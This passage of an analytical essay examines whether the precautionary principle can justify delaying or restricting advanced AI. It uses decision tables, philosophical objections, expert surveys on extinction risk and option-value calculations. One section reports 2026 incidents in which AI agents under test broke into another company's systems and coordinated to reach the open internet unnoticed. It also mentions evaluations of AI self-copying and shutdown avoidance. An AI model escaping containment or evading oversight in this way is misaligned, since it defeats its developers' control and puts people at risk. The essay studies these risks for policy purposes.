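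Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful only because people consider just some of the relevant effects. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2002) argues that they do this because they mind losses more than missed gains, trust nature too much, dwell on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect probabilities and overlook the side effects of regulation. This criticism can apply to both sides of the AI debate, since it is easy to overlook cures that never arrive or a kind of disaster that has never happened.

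According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall considers Sunstein's version a straw man, because most formulations apply only to severe threats and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Steel's historical research supports Randall's second point. In cases that critics cite as excessive precaution, Steel found that regulators had often imposed no restriction at all. Most of the restrictions they did impose were mild and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

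This is useful evidence about chemicals and food additives, but advanced AI has no comparable record. Critics also need only one case where both courses could end in disaster to show that the strong version can contradict itself.

### Manson's catastrophe principle

A stricter harm condition would exclude most of Sunstein's examples, since harms like those from water filters would not be catastrophic. In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson examined a version of the precautionary principle with such a condition, which he called the catastrophe principle. As Turner and Hartzell explain it, the harm must be catastrophic, but the knowledge condition is as weak as it can be, so the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe is enough to justify a remedy.

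Manson compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. A well-known objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe only to be safe. Similarly, for all anyone knows, any remedy might lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the catastrophe principle also counts against every remedy it recommends.

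The obvious response is to apply the principle only when harm is more than a mere possibility. Turner and Hartzell warn that if the principle applies only once scientists have good evidence of how likely and how bad the harm is, it no longer covers the uncertain cases people wanted it for. They conclude that nobody can make the principle precise without making it less plausible.

### A third column in the table

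Suppose the authority adds a third column to its table for the case, mentioned earlier, in which only advanced AI could stop a terrible pandemic. (A rival's AI could be the disaster instead, if there were rivals.)

| | Controllable | Uncontrollable | Controllable, and needed to stop a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Hold back | 60 | 0 | −1,000 |

The two options tie under maximin, at −1,000. If the authority breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, it proceeds, since 100 is better than 0. Its choice also depends on very small differences in how it values the pandemic. Under maximin, it would have to proceed if it set that value at −1,001 and hold back if it set it at −999.

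Under minimax regret, the authority now switches from holding back to proceeding. The largest regret of proceeding is still 1,000, in the second column. The largest regret of holding back rises from 40 to 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, in the third column.

These results would be the same if the chance of the pandemic were one in a million. With expected values, the likelihood matters. Let *c* be the chance that AI proves uncontrollable, as before, and *d* the chance of the third column. Proceeding has the higher expected value if

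100 − 1,100*c* > 60 − 60*c* − 1,060*d*,

which means that *c* must be below (40 + 1,060*d*) / 1,040. If *d* is 1 per cent, the threshold for *c* rises from about 3.8 to about 4.9 per cent. If *d* is one in a million, the threshold hardly moves.

An authority with even a rough idea of which disaster is more likely can still choose between its options. The objection is serious if the authority has no such idea, or if it has committed to a rule that ignores likelihood.

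### Attempts to exempt the precaution

Some defenders of the principle set a minimum standard of evidence so that decision-makers can ignore far-fetched threats. This would help in many cases. If computer scientists can describe how people might lose control of AI, but nobody can describe a pandemic that only AI could stop, a suitable standard excludes the pandemic from the decision. But Steel argues that the contradiction returns whenever the dangers of the precaution also meet the standard. No fixed standard can guarantee that only one side's dangers will qualify.

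Per Sandin suggests that a measure is precautionary only with respect to a particular danger, which depends on the context. In his earlier example of the surgeon, the antibiotics are a precaution against infection, and resistant bacteria are not part of that context. Similarly, an authority discussing loss of control could leave the pandemic out.

Steel sees no justification for deciding in a context where people disregard plausible and significant harm from their own actions. He thinks that appealing to such a context only strengthens Sunstein's case that the principle looks workable when people fix on one threat at a time. The critics' charge is that the principle gives contradictory answers within a single framing, and the table's three columns all belong to one framing. A defender might correctly point out that any decision rule can give different answers when people frame a problem narrowly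 or broadly, but that does not answer the charge.

Other defenders rely on the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The authority would do harm if it built an uncontrollable AI, but would only fail to stop the pandemic if it held back. Steel answers that this view cannot support regulation, which is what most people want the principle for. A government that bans a chemical is acting, so its duty not to do harm covers the harm the ban causes. It bans the chemical because it has a duty to protect people, which on this view is the weaker duty.

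The distinction works better for a developer deciding whether to build something. A company that declines to train a model does not harm the people the model might have helped, at least as most people understand harm. But a state that stops companies from training models is in the same position as the government that bans a chemical.

### Steel's tests of consistency and efficiency

Steel thinks the answer lies in proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat. In its usual form this is too vague to help. Defenders often point out that a precaution need not be a ban, but a milder measure can also be dangerous enough to trigger the principle. Steel therefore divides proportionality into two tests:

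- *Consistency.* The version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it.
- *Efficiency.* Among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly.

If no version of the precautionary principle can consistently recommend a measure in the circumstances, the principle cannot justify that measure. Steel mentions preemptive war as a possible example, with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq in mind.

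Suppose a version of the precautionary principle prohibits any activity that might cause a global catastrophe. A permanent government ban on advanced AI would fail the consistency test, because the ban might itself cause a catastrophe by leaving people defenceless against a pandemic. A crash programme to build AI before the next pandemic would also fail, because it might end in loss of control. Neither side can use the principle when its knowledge condition requires only that a catastrophe be possible.

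The government could instead use a version of the principle that applies only when scientists have identified a specific mechanism for the harm and have some experimental evidence for it. This version supports the ban if the evidence about loss of control meets that standard and the evidence about disasters that only AI could prevent does not. That could change as scientists learn more, which is a problem for a ban meant to be permanent.

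A delay that ends once developers pass agreed tests showing they can control their systems is easier to defend than a ban. To show that such a delay is inconsistent with precaution, a critic would need evidence that a disaster might strike during it, that advanced AI would otherwise have arrived in time to prevent the disaster, and that nothing else would prevent it. The government could also agree in advance to lift the delay if such a danger appeared, or exempt narrow systems that design vaccines. But if nobody could ever pass the tests, the delay would amount to a ban and have to meet the same standard as one.

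If both the ban and the delay are consistent, the government should choose the one that costs less under the efficiency test, probably the delay. An even less costly measure, such as stricter security during training, would be better than either if it gave enough protection. The two tests do not determine how much protection is enough, so the government would have to judge that from how severe and plausible the threat is. Steel adds that officials should not compare costs in a way that lets scientific uncertainty postpone precautions indefinitely.

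I think of the consistency test as replacing a contradiction with silence.

If every option violates the principle, it justifies none of them, and the government must decide on other grounds. Advocates can also abuse the freedom to adjust the principle's conditions by looking for a version that gives the result they want. Their opponents can at least check whether that version would also rule out the advocates' own proposal.

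### Peterson's impossibility results

The philosopher Martin Peterson argues more generally that precaution conflicts with basic requirements of rational choice. In *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), he concludes from two theorems that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes, where "fatal" covers any outcome bad enough to call for precaution.

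One theorem concerns a rule for minimising the chance of catastrophe. Under this rule, the option less likely to end in catastrophe should be chosen, and options equally likely to end in catastrophe are equally good. Peterson sets this rule against the requirement that, other things equal, an option is better if a bad outcome is less likely. Suppose the authority must choose between two designs for an AI system.

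| | Kills a billion people | Kills everyone | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 4% | 1% | 95% |
| Design B | 1% | 4% | 95% |

Both designs have a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, so under the rule they are equally good. This contradicts Peterson's requirement, under which design A is better because the only difference between the designs is that the worse catastrophe is more likely with design B.

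The contradiction depends on treating equal chances of catastrophe as equally good. The philosopher Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, accepts that an advocate of precaution might drop that clause and decide such cases on other grounds, such as how bad each catastrophe would be. The remaining rule avoids this contradiction but is still crude, because it would require the authority to prefer a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone to a 5.1 per cent chance of killing a billion people.

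Peterson's other theorem uses a weaker rule, which he thinks no advocate of precaution could reasonably reject. It requires the authority to avoid the option more likely to lead to catastrophe only if the catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. This rule conflicts with what he calls an Archimedean condition, roughly that a better chance of ordinary benefits can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe.

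Suppose a cautious plan has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 10 per cent chance of great benefits, while a bold plan has a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance of great benefits. Otherwise, each brings modest benefits. If 2 per cent is sufficiently more than 1 per cent, Peterson's rule requires the authority to reject the bold plan. Anyone who would accept the bold plan, or a similar trade-off, has to give up the rule.

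### Boyer-Kassem's reply and Stewart's generalisation

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of the theorem about trade-offs but rejects its premises. He mainly argues that people who think some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to make up for them have already rejected the Archimedean condition, so it is no criticism that their view conflicts with it. In a further reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), he quotes Peterson's admission that the intuition behind the condition "is at odds with the precautionary principle". Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and that the choice between them depends on how people value outcomes.

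He also objects that Peterson's rule considers only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a team has to repair a leaking nuclear plant by one of two methods. Suppose the plant has at most one hidden fault. Method Y kills the team if one particular fault is present, which has a 10 per cent chance. Method X kills them if any of eight other faults is present, each with a 4 per cent chance. Peterson's rule favours method X because 4 is less than 10, even though the total chance of death with that method is 32 per cent. If an analyst lists the eight faults as one, the rule favours method Y. This would be a serious defect in a rule for AI, since people might lose control of AI in many different ways.

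Boyer-Kassem also objected at first that the theorem requires a full list of possible outcomes, which people often lack. Peterson replied that it requires only that people could rank the outcomes if they had more information. Boyer-Kassem accepted this for likelihoods but not for values. Some outcomes may be incommensurable, meaning nobody could rank them however much they knew, and he doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to such cases.

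Stewart has since extended Peterson's result. Peterson assumed that a decision-maker can rank all the options. Stewart assumes only that the decision-maker finds at least one option acceptable in any list. Two options may both be acceptable because they are equally good or because nobody can compare them. Stewart also allows for events whose likelihoods nobody can compare, so his results cover deep uncertainty. One of his examples is whether slowing AI research would help prevent human extinction or would delay large improvements in millions of lives.

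Both of Peterson's conflicts still arise under these assumptions. The theorem about trade-offs now requires only one pair of options in which the one with the sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Stewart's version of the rule also seems to avoid the problem with the nuclear plant, because it counts together all the circumstances in which an option leads to the same catastrophe.

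A person can consistently deny that any such pair exists, so this does not answer Boyer-Kassem's main point. But it does show that their position has to be extreme, because they would have to reject the bold plan even if its benefits included a cure for every cancer. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves similar results for two formulations of the principle and likewise thinks their significance depends on a person's existing commitments.

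### Which versions survive

The results show that nobody can consistently treat options with equal chances of catastrophe as equally good and also prefer that the worse catastrophe be less likely. Adopting Peterson's weaker rule is also inconsistent with accepting any of the trade-offs it excludes. Maximin fails Peterson's requirement too, although the theorems do not apply to it directly because it is not a rule about likelihood. Designs A and B have the same worst outcome, so under maximin neither is better.

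Supporters can defend a rule that puts avoiding catastrophe before everything else if they refuse trade-offs. Stewart discusses one such rule, from Paul Bartha and his coauthors, under which the authority first avoids catastrophe and then maximises expected utility. If the authority can compare likelihoods, it can also choose between the options in the three-column table by picking whichever has the lower chance of disaster. But it would have to give up any amount of ordinary benefit for a small reduction in that chance.

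Stewart explores the opposite order. The authority first keeps only the options that are best at some credible probability. It then chooses the one whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose it can fund one of two safety methods, exactly one of which will work, or take a guaranteed benefit of 40. A method is worth 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the chance that the first method works is somewhere between 10 and 90 per cent. An authority that compared only the lowest expected values would take the 40, since each method's expected value could be as low as 10. It would discard the 40 under Stewart's order, because at every probability one of the methods has an expected value of at least 50.

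Buchak's rule and the other rules that allow trade-offs also survive, however cautious they are, because they allow some increase in the chance of catastrophe in return for benefits. The theorems do not affect the weak claim, which does not rank options. Peterson himself would keep the principle as a guide to belief. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, he wants decision-makers to prefer false alarms to missed dangers and to consider the views of all experts.

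*Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty*, an article on human genomics and AI, treats the principle as a general guide to policy rather than a definitive tool for making decisions. The theorems don't apply to a general guide, but they do apply once someone has to write a specific rule. The same is true of a requirement that developers show their systems to be safe. The requirement doesn't rank options, but the regulator still needs a standard for approving systems. If it refuses every system with a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits, it is following Peterson's rule and cannot consistently make an exception for a system that would do enough good.

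## How plausible a catastrophe must be before precaution applies

If the precautionary principle applied to every catastrophe people can imagine, it would apply to everything they do. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, quote the philosopher Christian Munthe, who points out that even the most trivial activity might lead to something terrible. Any precaution might do so too, and that possibility defeated Manson's catastrophe principle. To guide an authority's decisions, the precautionary principle therefore needs a knowledge condition that some imaginable disasters meet and others fail.

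### Where to put the threshold

One proposal is to set a minimum probability. Under the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, courts do not concern themselves with trifles, and in the 1980s the American Food and Drug Administration applied the idea to cancer. Very many substances can cause cancer in principle, but the agency thought it should ignore those that were extremely unlikely to do so in the amounts people use. Carter and Peterson agree that taking precautions against a food additive with a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 19 billion would be absurd. They add that the probability need not come from a record of past cases. Experts can judge it instead, and they only have to establish that it is below the limit.

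It is hard to estimate the probability of catastrophe from an AI system more capable than any so far. After looking at the same evidence, one expert may estimate one in a thousand and another one in a billion.

Some regulators require evidence of harm instead of a minimum probability. A British interdepartmental group on risk assessment, for example, wanted good reason to believe that empirical evidence could show that harm may occur. But evidence can be strong because it points to a high probability of harm or because it makes the probability estimate reliable. In an example from Carter and Peterson, you know for certain that one activity has a 30 per cent chance of wiping out a species of salmon, and you have weak grounds for thinking that another has an 80 per cent chance. A rule that requires only "some evidence" does not settle which activity to restrict.

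The philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, asks instead whether the harm is a "real possibility". This means that there are good grounds for taking it seriously, even if its probability is vague or unreliable. He suggests several things to look at:

- whether scientists understand the mechanism that would produce the harm;
- whether independent lines of evidence point to it;
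- how far qualified experts agree;
- whether the system is of a kind that produces surprises;
- whether anything similar has happened before.

Hopster says that the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet passes this test and that the alleged health effects of 5G networks fail it. He admits that the boundary is vague, and he does not say how many of the signs are needed to pass.

Another philosopher, Rupert Read, doubts in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that anyone could say how plausible a catastrophe must be. He thinks that telling credible threats from mad ones, such as the revenge of a Giant Pumpkin, takes judgment and that no algorithm can do it. Doubts need grounds, and there are none for fearing the pumpkin. This is fair, but few disputed threats are so easy to dismiss. Read judged that a takeover by AI need not occupy philosophers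 much, because climate breakdown or a deliberate retreat from high technology would come first. Others who take precaution just as seriously have judged the opposite.

### When the estimate itself is doubtful

Carter and Peterson raise a puzzle for anyone who demands evidence when evidence is lacking. Suppose a study puts the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but the study has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. A regulator who multiplies the two figures gets one in 100 billion. By this method, a less reliable study makes the substance look safer, which is clearly wrong.

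The regulator could set a separate limit for each figure. Suppose it ignores a risk only if the chance of harm is below one in a million and it is at least 95 per cent confident of that estimate. This rule also seems wrong, because the regulator would ignore a risk just under one in a million if its confidence were 95.1 per cent, but would have to guard against a risk of one in a billion if its confidence were 94.9 per cent.

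Hopster replies that multiplying is correct as long as the outcome stays fixed and is already the worst anyone can realistically expect. If the evidence for that outcome turns out to be weak, there is less reason to take precautions against it. He thinks Carter and Peterson's intuition that doubt calls for more caution relies on the thought that things might turn out even worse.

His reply works for shaky alarms but not for shaky reassurance, and the cancer study is reassurance. Multiplying leaves out what happens if the study is wrong. Suppose that in that case the chance of cancer would be one in a thousand. The overall chance is then

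0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand, a million times the study's figure. Now suppose that an argument puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50 per cent, that the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being sound, and that the chance would otherwise be one in a thousand. The overall chance is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 per cent. Doubt about an estimate pulls the answer towards whatever one would have believed without it. This removes the paradox, but it does not supply the missing number. For AI, people disagree most about what to believe when they set the doubtful arguments aside.

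### Whether the bar falls as the stakes rise

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". An emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, and Price thinks the debate about AI should be uneven in the same way, with a much heavier burden of proof on those who would set the danger aside.

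Price uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from an AI that threatens humanity. He also recalls the *Challenger* space shuttle, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while their engineers put the chance at about one in 100.

In a 2005 examination of calls to halt research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering, the philosopher Steve Clarke argued, like Sunstein and Manson, that any version of the principle strong enough to support significant restrictions contradicts itself, and that weaker versions don't support such restrictions. For example, if a one-in-10-million chance that AI will cause a catastrophe is enough to require halting AI research, then a one-in-10-million chance that only AI could stop a plague is enough to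 forbid halting that research.

Price's rule mostly concerns what people should take seriously, and it seems right for that purpose, because investigating a danger seldom causes a comparable disaster. Clarke was writing about restrictions, which can have dangers of their own, and a very low bar admits those dangers too. Hopster's version helps to reconcile the two views by applying two tests in order. First, the threat must be a real possibility, however terrible it would be. If it passes that test, higher stakes reduce the amount of evidence that precaution requires. Clarke's objection still holds if the possible disasters from restricting and from not restricting both pass the first test, or if both fail it.

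If the plausibility required for precaution depends on the stakes, someone must also judge how high the stakes are. Carter and Peterson point out that the loss of a salmon species is grave to an environmental regulator and trivial to a construction company. If anyone's alarm can lower the threshold, it will be low in nearly every case. If the regulator averages over everyone's interests, the threshold will hardly move, because each side's position stays the same whatever the actual damage. Human extinction mostly avoids this problem because the company's owners would die too, but the problem remains for catastrophes from which somebody would gain, such as an extreme concentration of power.

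### What experts estimate

When Clarke wrote, there was little to examine except scenarios, but by late 2026 there are several large surveys of experts. In the latest round of a survey series begun in 2016, the research group AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2023. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 2,052 of them replied, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 after removing those it had invited by mistake. The survey took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

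The best-known survey question is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 round, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers in the newest round gave 1 per cent or less and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

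The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. The median expert's estimates were 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100 if AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. An earlier wave of the panel had 277 experts, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

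*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a third survey, in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if the world carried on as usual. With what the paper calls pragmatic mitigations, five still had a chance above 10 per cent. But "catastrophic" covered anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion and, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

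| Survey | Respondents | What would have to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 10% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Panel of experts (277 in an earlier wave) | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 experts | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable civic damage, within five years | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

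Estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. In LEAP's survey, the median expert put the chance of an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62 per cent. That is more than ten times the estimate for the larger catastrophe by the same date, even assuming rapid progress.

Individuals differ far more than these medians suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people mean different things by "doom". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there was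 no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, thinks 10 per cent within a decade is not unreasonable, though International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

None of these figures is a measured frequency. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey replied, and they may be more or less worried than those who did not. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median of about 50 per cent to a similar question, though it differed from the researchers in other ways too. Wording also matters. In the AI Impacts survey, the researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but expected the automation of every occupation only by 2098. The answers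 to these similar questions were 56 years apart, and the answers about extinction may be just as sensitive to wording.

The surveys are better evidence that the danger is a real possibility than of how likely it is. Three quarters of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance at 1 per cent or more, which is millions of times higher than the cancer risk from the food additive. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the chance would still be above any ordinary *de minimis* limit. But the surveys cannot settle a choice that depends on whether the chance is above or below 3.8 per cent, as in the authority's original table. LEAP's two medians for 2100 lie on either side of that figure.

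### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until recently, nearly all the evidence for loss of control came from arguments and laboratory experiments. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, and that the researchers running the test had not known. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI and METR, an independent research group, later described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

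The incidents show that AI agents can cross boundaries their developers meant to hold, alone or together, and that the people in charge may not notice at the time. They do not show that the agents would have resisted being switched off or could have killed anyone. In Hopster's terms, there is now a precedent for the early steps of one mechanism that might lead to catastrophe, but none for the later steps.

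This may still count for more with sceptics than another survey would. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together forecasters who were worried about AI and forecasters who were not. Theoretical arguments seldom persuaded the sceptics, but real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views. One of the strongest tests was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, which goes some way beyond a break-in during a test.

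### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can accept all of these facts and still deny that they establish a real possibility of catastrophe. Knowing how to build AI systems does not make researchers good at forecasting what societies will do with them. Nobody has ever checked a forecast of extinction against the result, so a median of 10 per cent may reflect little more than what sounds reasonable to colleagues. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the way AI Impacts frames its question, and reports critics who think the subject distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely.

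The sceptic can also offer a rival account of how AI will affect society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. It may change a great deal, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and rearrange their work around them. People would therefore have time to find and correct failures. The incidents of 2026 fit this account quite well. Security failed, the companies found out and disclosed it, and outsiders studied what had gone wrong.

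One reply is that even slow progress leaves a risk worth worrying about. LEAP's slower scenario is close to what the sceptic expects, at least until 2030, and the median expert still gave a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill hundreds of millions of people. A sceptic who distrusts such estimates can reject this one too, but then has no estimate at all. On Price's view the sceptic needs one, or at least very strong grounds for confidence, because wrongly dismissing the danger would do so much harm.

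The incidents also expose a gap in the argument about slow adoption, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested at the company that built them. Slow adoption by businesses limits the harm that AI can do through the economy, but not the harm it might do from inside a laboratory. Correcting failures as they arise works only while each failure is small enough to survive. The sceptic has not shown that failures will stay that small, though nobody has shown that they won't.

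On this evidence, catastrophe from AI seems to be a real possibility in Hopster's sense, though a less well-supported one than the collapse of an ice sheet. Experts broadly agree that the chance is not negligible, researchers have observed part of a mechanism that could cause it, and AI systems have already surprised their makers. But no such catastrophe has happened before, and experts don't agree on how likely one is.

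### Acting before the evidence is in

An authority that accepts this must still decide when to act. If it acts now, it may choose useless measures or give up large benefits to avoid a danger that never existed. If it waits for better evidence, that evidence may be the harm itself. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has warned that AI may not leave decades to respond, as climate change did.

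Researchers disagree about how fast AI should progress. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent wanted faster progress over the next five years, 29 per cent wanted the current pace and 34 per cent wanted slower progress. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted, or the surveys may have reached different people.

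Hopster suggests matching the precaution to the kind of uncertainty. If scientists have only preliminary findings, more research may be the right precaution. If the uncertainty comes from the nature of the system, research will not remove it soon, and resources should go elsewhere. AI involves both kinds. Researchers can study why current agents escape from tests, but they cannot yet observe the behavior of much more capable systems.

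The evidence therefore supports some precautions much better than others. The incidents already provide nearly enough justification for tighter containment of agents under test, which would be sensible even if AI proved to be a normal technology. A long halt would need more justification, because it would also have to pass Steel's consistency test. The authority could decide in advance which findings would lead it to tighten or relax its rules. Results from the test for self-copying and avoiding shutdown would be a good choice, because both worried and sceptical forecasters considered such evaluations informative before anyone knew the result.

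## The case for delay when one decision-maker controls AI development

Suppose again that a single authority controls all AI development, so it faces only its own uncertainty. The case for precaution should be strongest here, without competition to complicate it.

### Gardiner's conditions applied to AI

AI meets some of Gardiner's conditions for following maximin better than others.

The authority has no reliable probability of catastrophe, only expert estimates that differ enormously. The expert surveys fit Rawls's condition on uncertainty well, since it requires only that the basis for any estimate be very insecure, not that the decision-maker be totally ignorant.

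Proceeding could also lead to an outcome that hardly anyone could accept, and this threat is realistic if an AI catastrophe is a real possibility in Hopster's sense. A sceptic who regards AI as a normal technology will reject this step and so need not consider the rest of the argument.

Steel's version of the conditions requires that the precaution be certain to work. A halt by the only developer prevents an AI catastrophe while the halt lasts. When it ends, the danger is the same as before unless people have used the time to make AI safer or learn how dangerous it is. A halt also does not protect anyone from nuclear war or engineered pandemics. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) assumes a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year that something other than AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

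Gardiner's remaining condition is that the decision-maker cares little for what the precaution gives up. A permanent ban on advanced AI fails this condition if the technology could cure most major diseases, as many of its developers expect. A delay of a year or two comes much closer to meeting it, since most people would still get most of the benefits. But the value of a short delay depends mostly on what people do with the time.

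### The value of waiting to learn

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. As Sunstein (2008) explains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, they assumed that the logging was practically irreversible, while the authorities could still log a standing forest later. If the authorities do not yet know the costs and benefits, it is worth giving something up to wait for that information. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open option value. Claude Henry, another economist, published a similar result the same year.

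Fisher later specified that option value arises only when people are uncertain about future costs and benefits, have some prospect of learning more with time, and have at least one irreversible alternative. Building an uncontrollable AI is about as irreversible as a decision can be, and the costs and benefits of AI are clearly uncertain. The prospect of learning more is harder to judge.

The authority's table does not include anything the authority might learn before it decides. Suppose it can now wait for a fixed period before deciding, which lowers its payoff by 10. It puts the chance that AI proves uncontrollable at 3 per cent.

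- If it proceeds now, the expected value is 0.97 × 100 − 0.03 × 1,000 = 67.
- If it waits, learns the truth and proceeds only if AI is controllable, the expected value is 0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × 0 − 10 = 87.
- If it waits, learns nothing and then proceeds anyway, the expected value is 67 − 10 = 57.

Delay therefore gains 20 if the authority learns the truth and loses 10 if it learns nothing. If these are the only two outcomes and the first has probability *q*, waiting is worth 57 + 30*q*, which is better than proceeding at once if *q* is more than one in three.

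Research is more likely to produce an imperfect test of whether a system can be controlled than a definite answer. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of uncontrollable systems and wrongly fails 10 per cent of controllable ones, and the authority holds back whenever a system fails. Waiting for this test is worth about 77, which is better than proceeding at once. But if the test catches only half of the uncontrollable systems and wrongly fails 30 per cent of the controllable ones, waiting is worth about 60, and the authority would do better to proceed at once.

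The prospect of learning also makes the disputed probability matter less. For any chance of catastrophe *c*, waiting and learning the truth is worth

100(1 − *c*) − 10 = 90 − 100*c*.

Waiting is worth more than proceeding if *c* is above 1 per cent, and more than holding back for good if *c* is below 75 per cent. Without the option of waiting to learn, the authority had to know whether *c* was above or below 3.8 per cent. With it, an expert who puts *c* at 2 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent can agree to wait. Minimax regret also favours waiting, because its largest regret is 10, against 40 for holding back for good and 1,000 for proceeding. Maximin still favours holding back for good, because waiting would leave the authority worse off if AI proved uncontrollable.

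If the authority has only an even chance of learning the truth, waiting is best when *c* is between 2 and 50 per cent. That range is still wide, but it shrinks as the chance of learning falls.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein turns this reasoning into the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. It holds that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. Keeping an option open may require sacrifices other than money. For example, people who live where divorce is difficult may go to great lengths to keep their freedom before they marry.

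Delaying AI development is a precaution that keeps future options open. The equivalent precaution for climate change is to cut emissions now, because greenhouse gases build up during any wait for better science. Sunstein thinks waiting to learn makes sense only if people lose very little by it, so the decision-maker has to consider what people would lose from a delay.

Some of the harm from delay is irreversible too. If AI would have cured a disease next year, a one-year delay means that some people die whom the cure would have saved, and a later cure cannot bring them back. Sunstein warns that with this principle, as with precaution in general, there may be dangers on all sides. Fisher likewise concluded that irreversibility does not determine, in the abstract, whether to invest in climate protection sooner or later.

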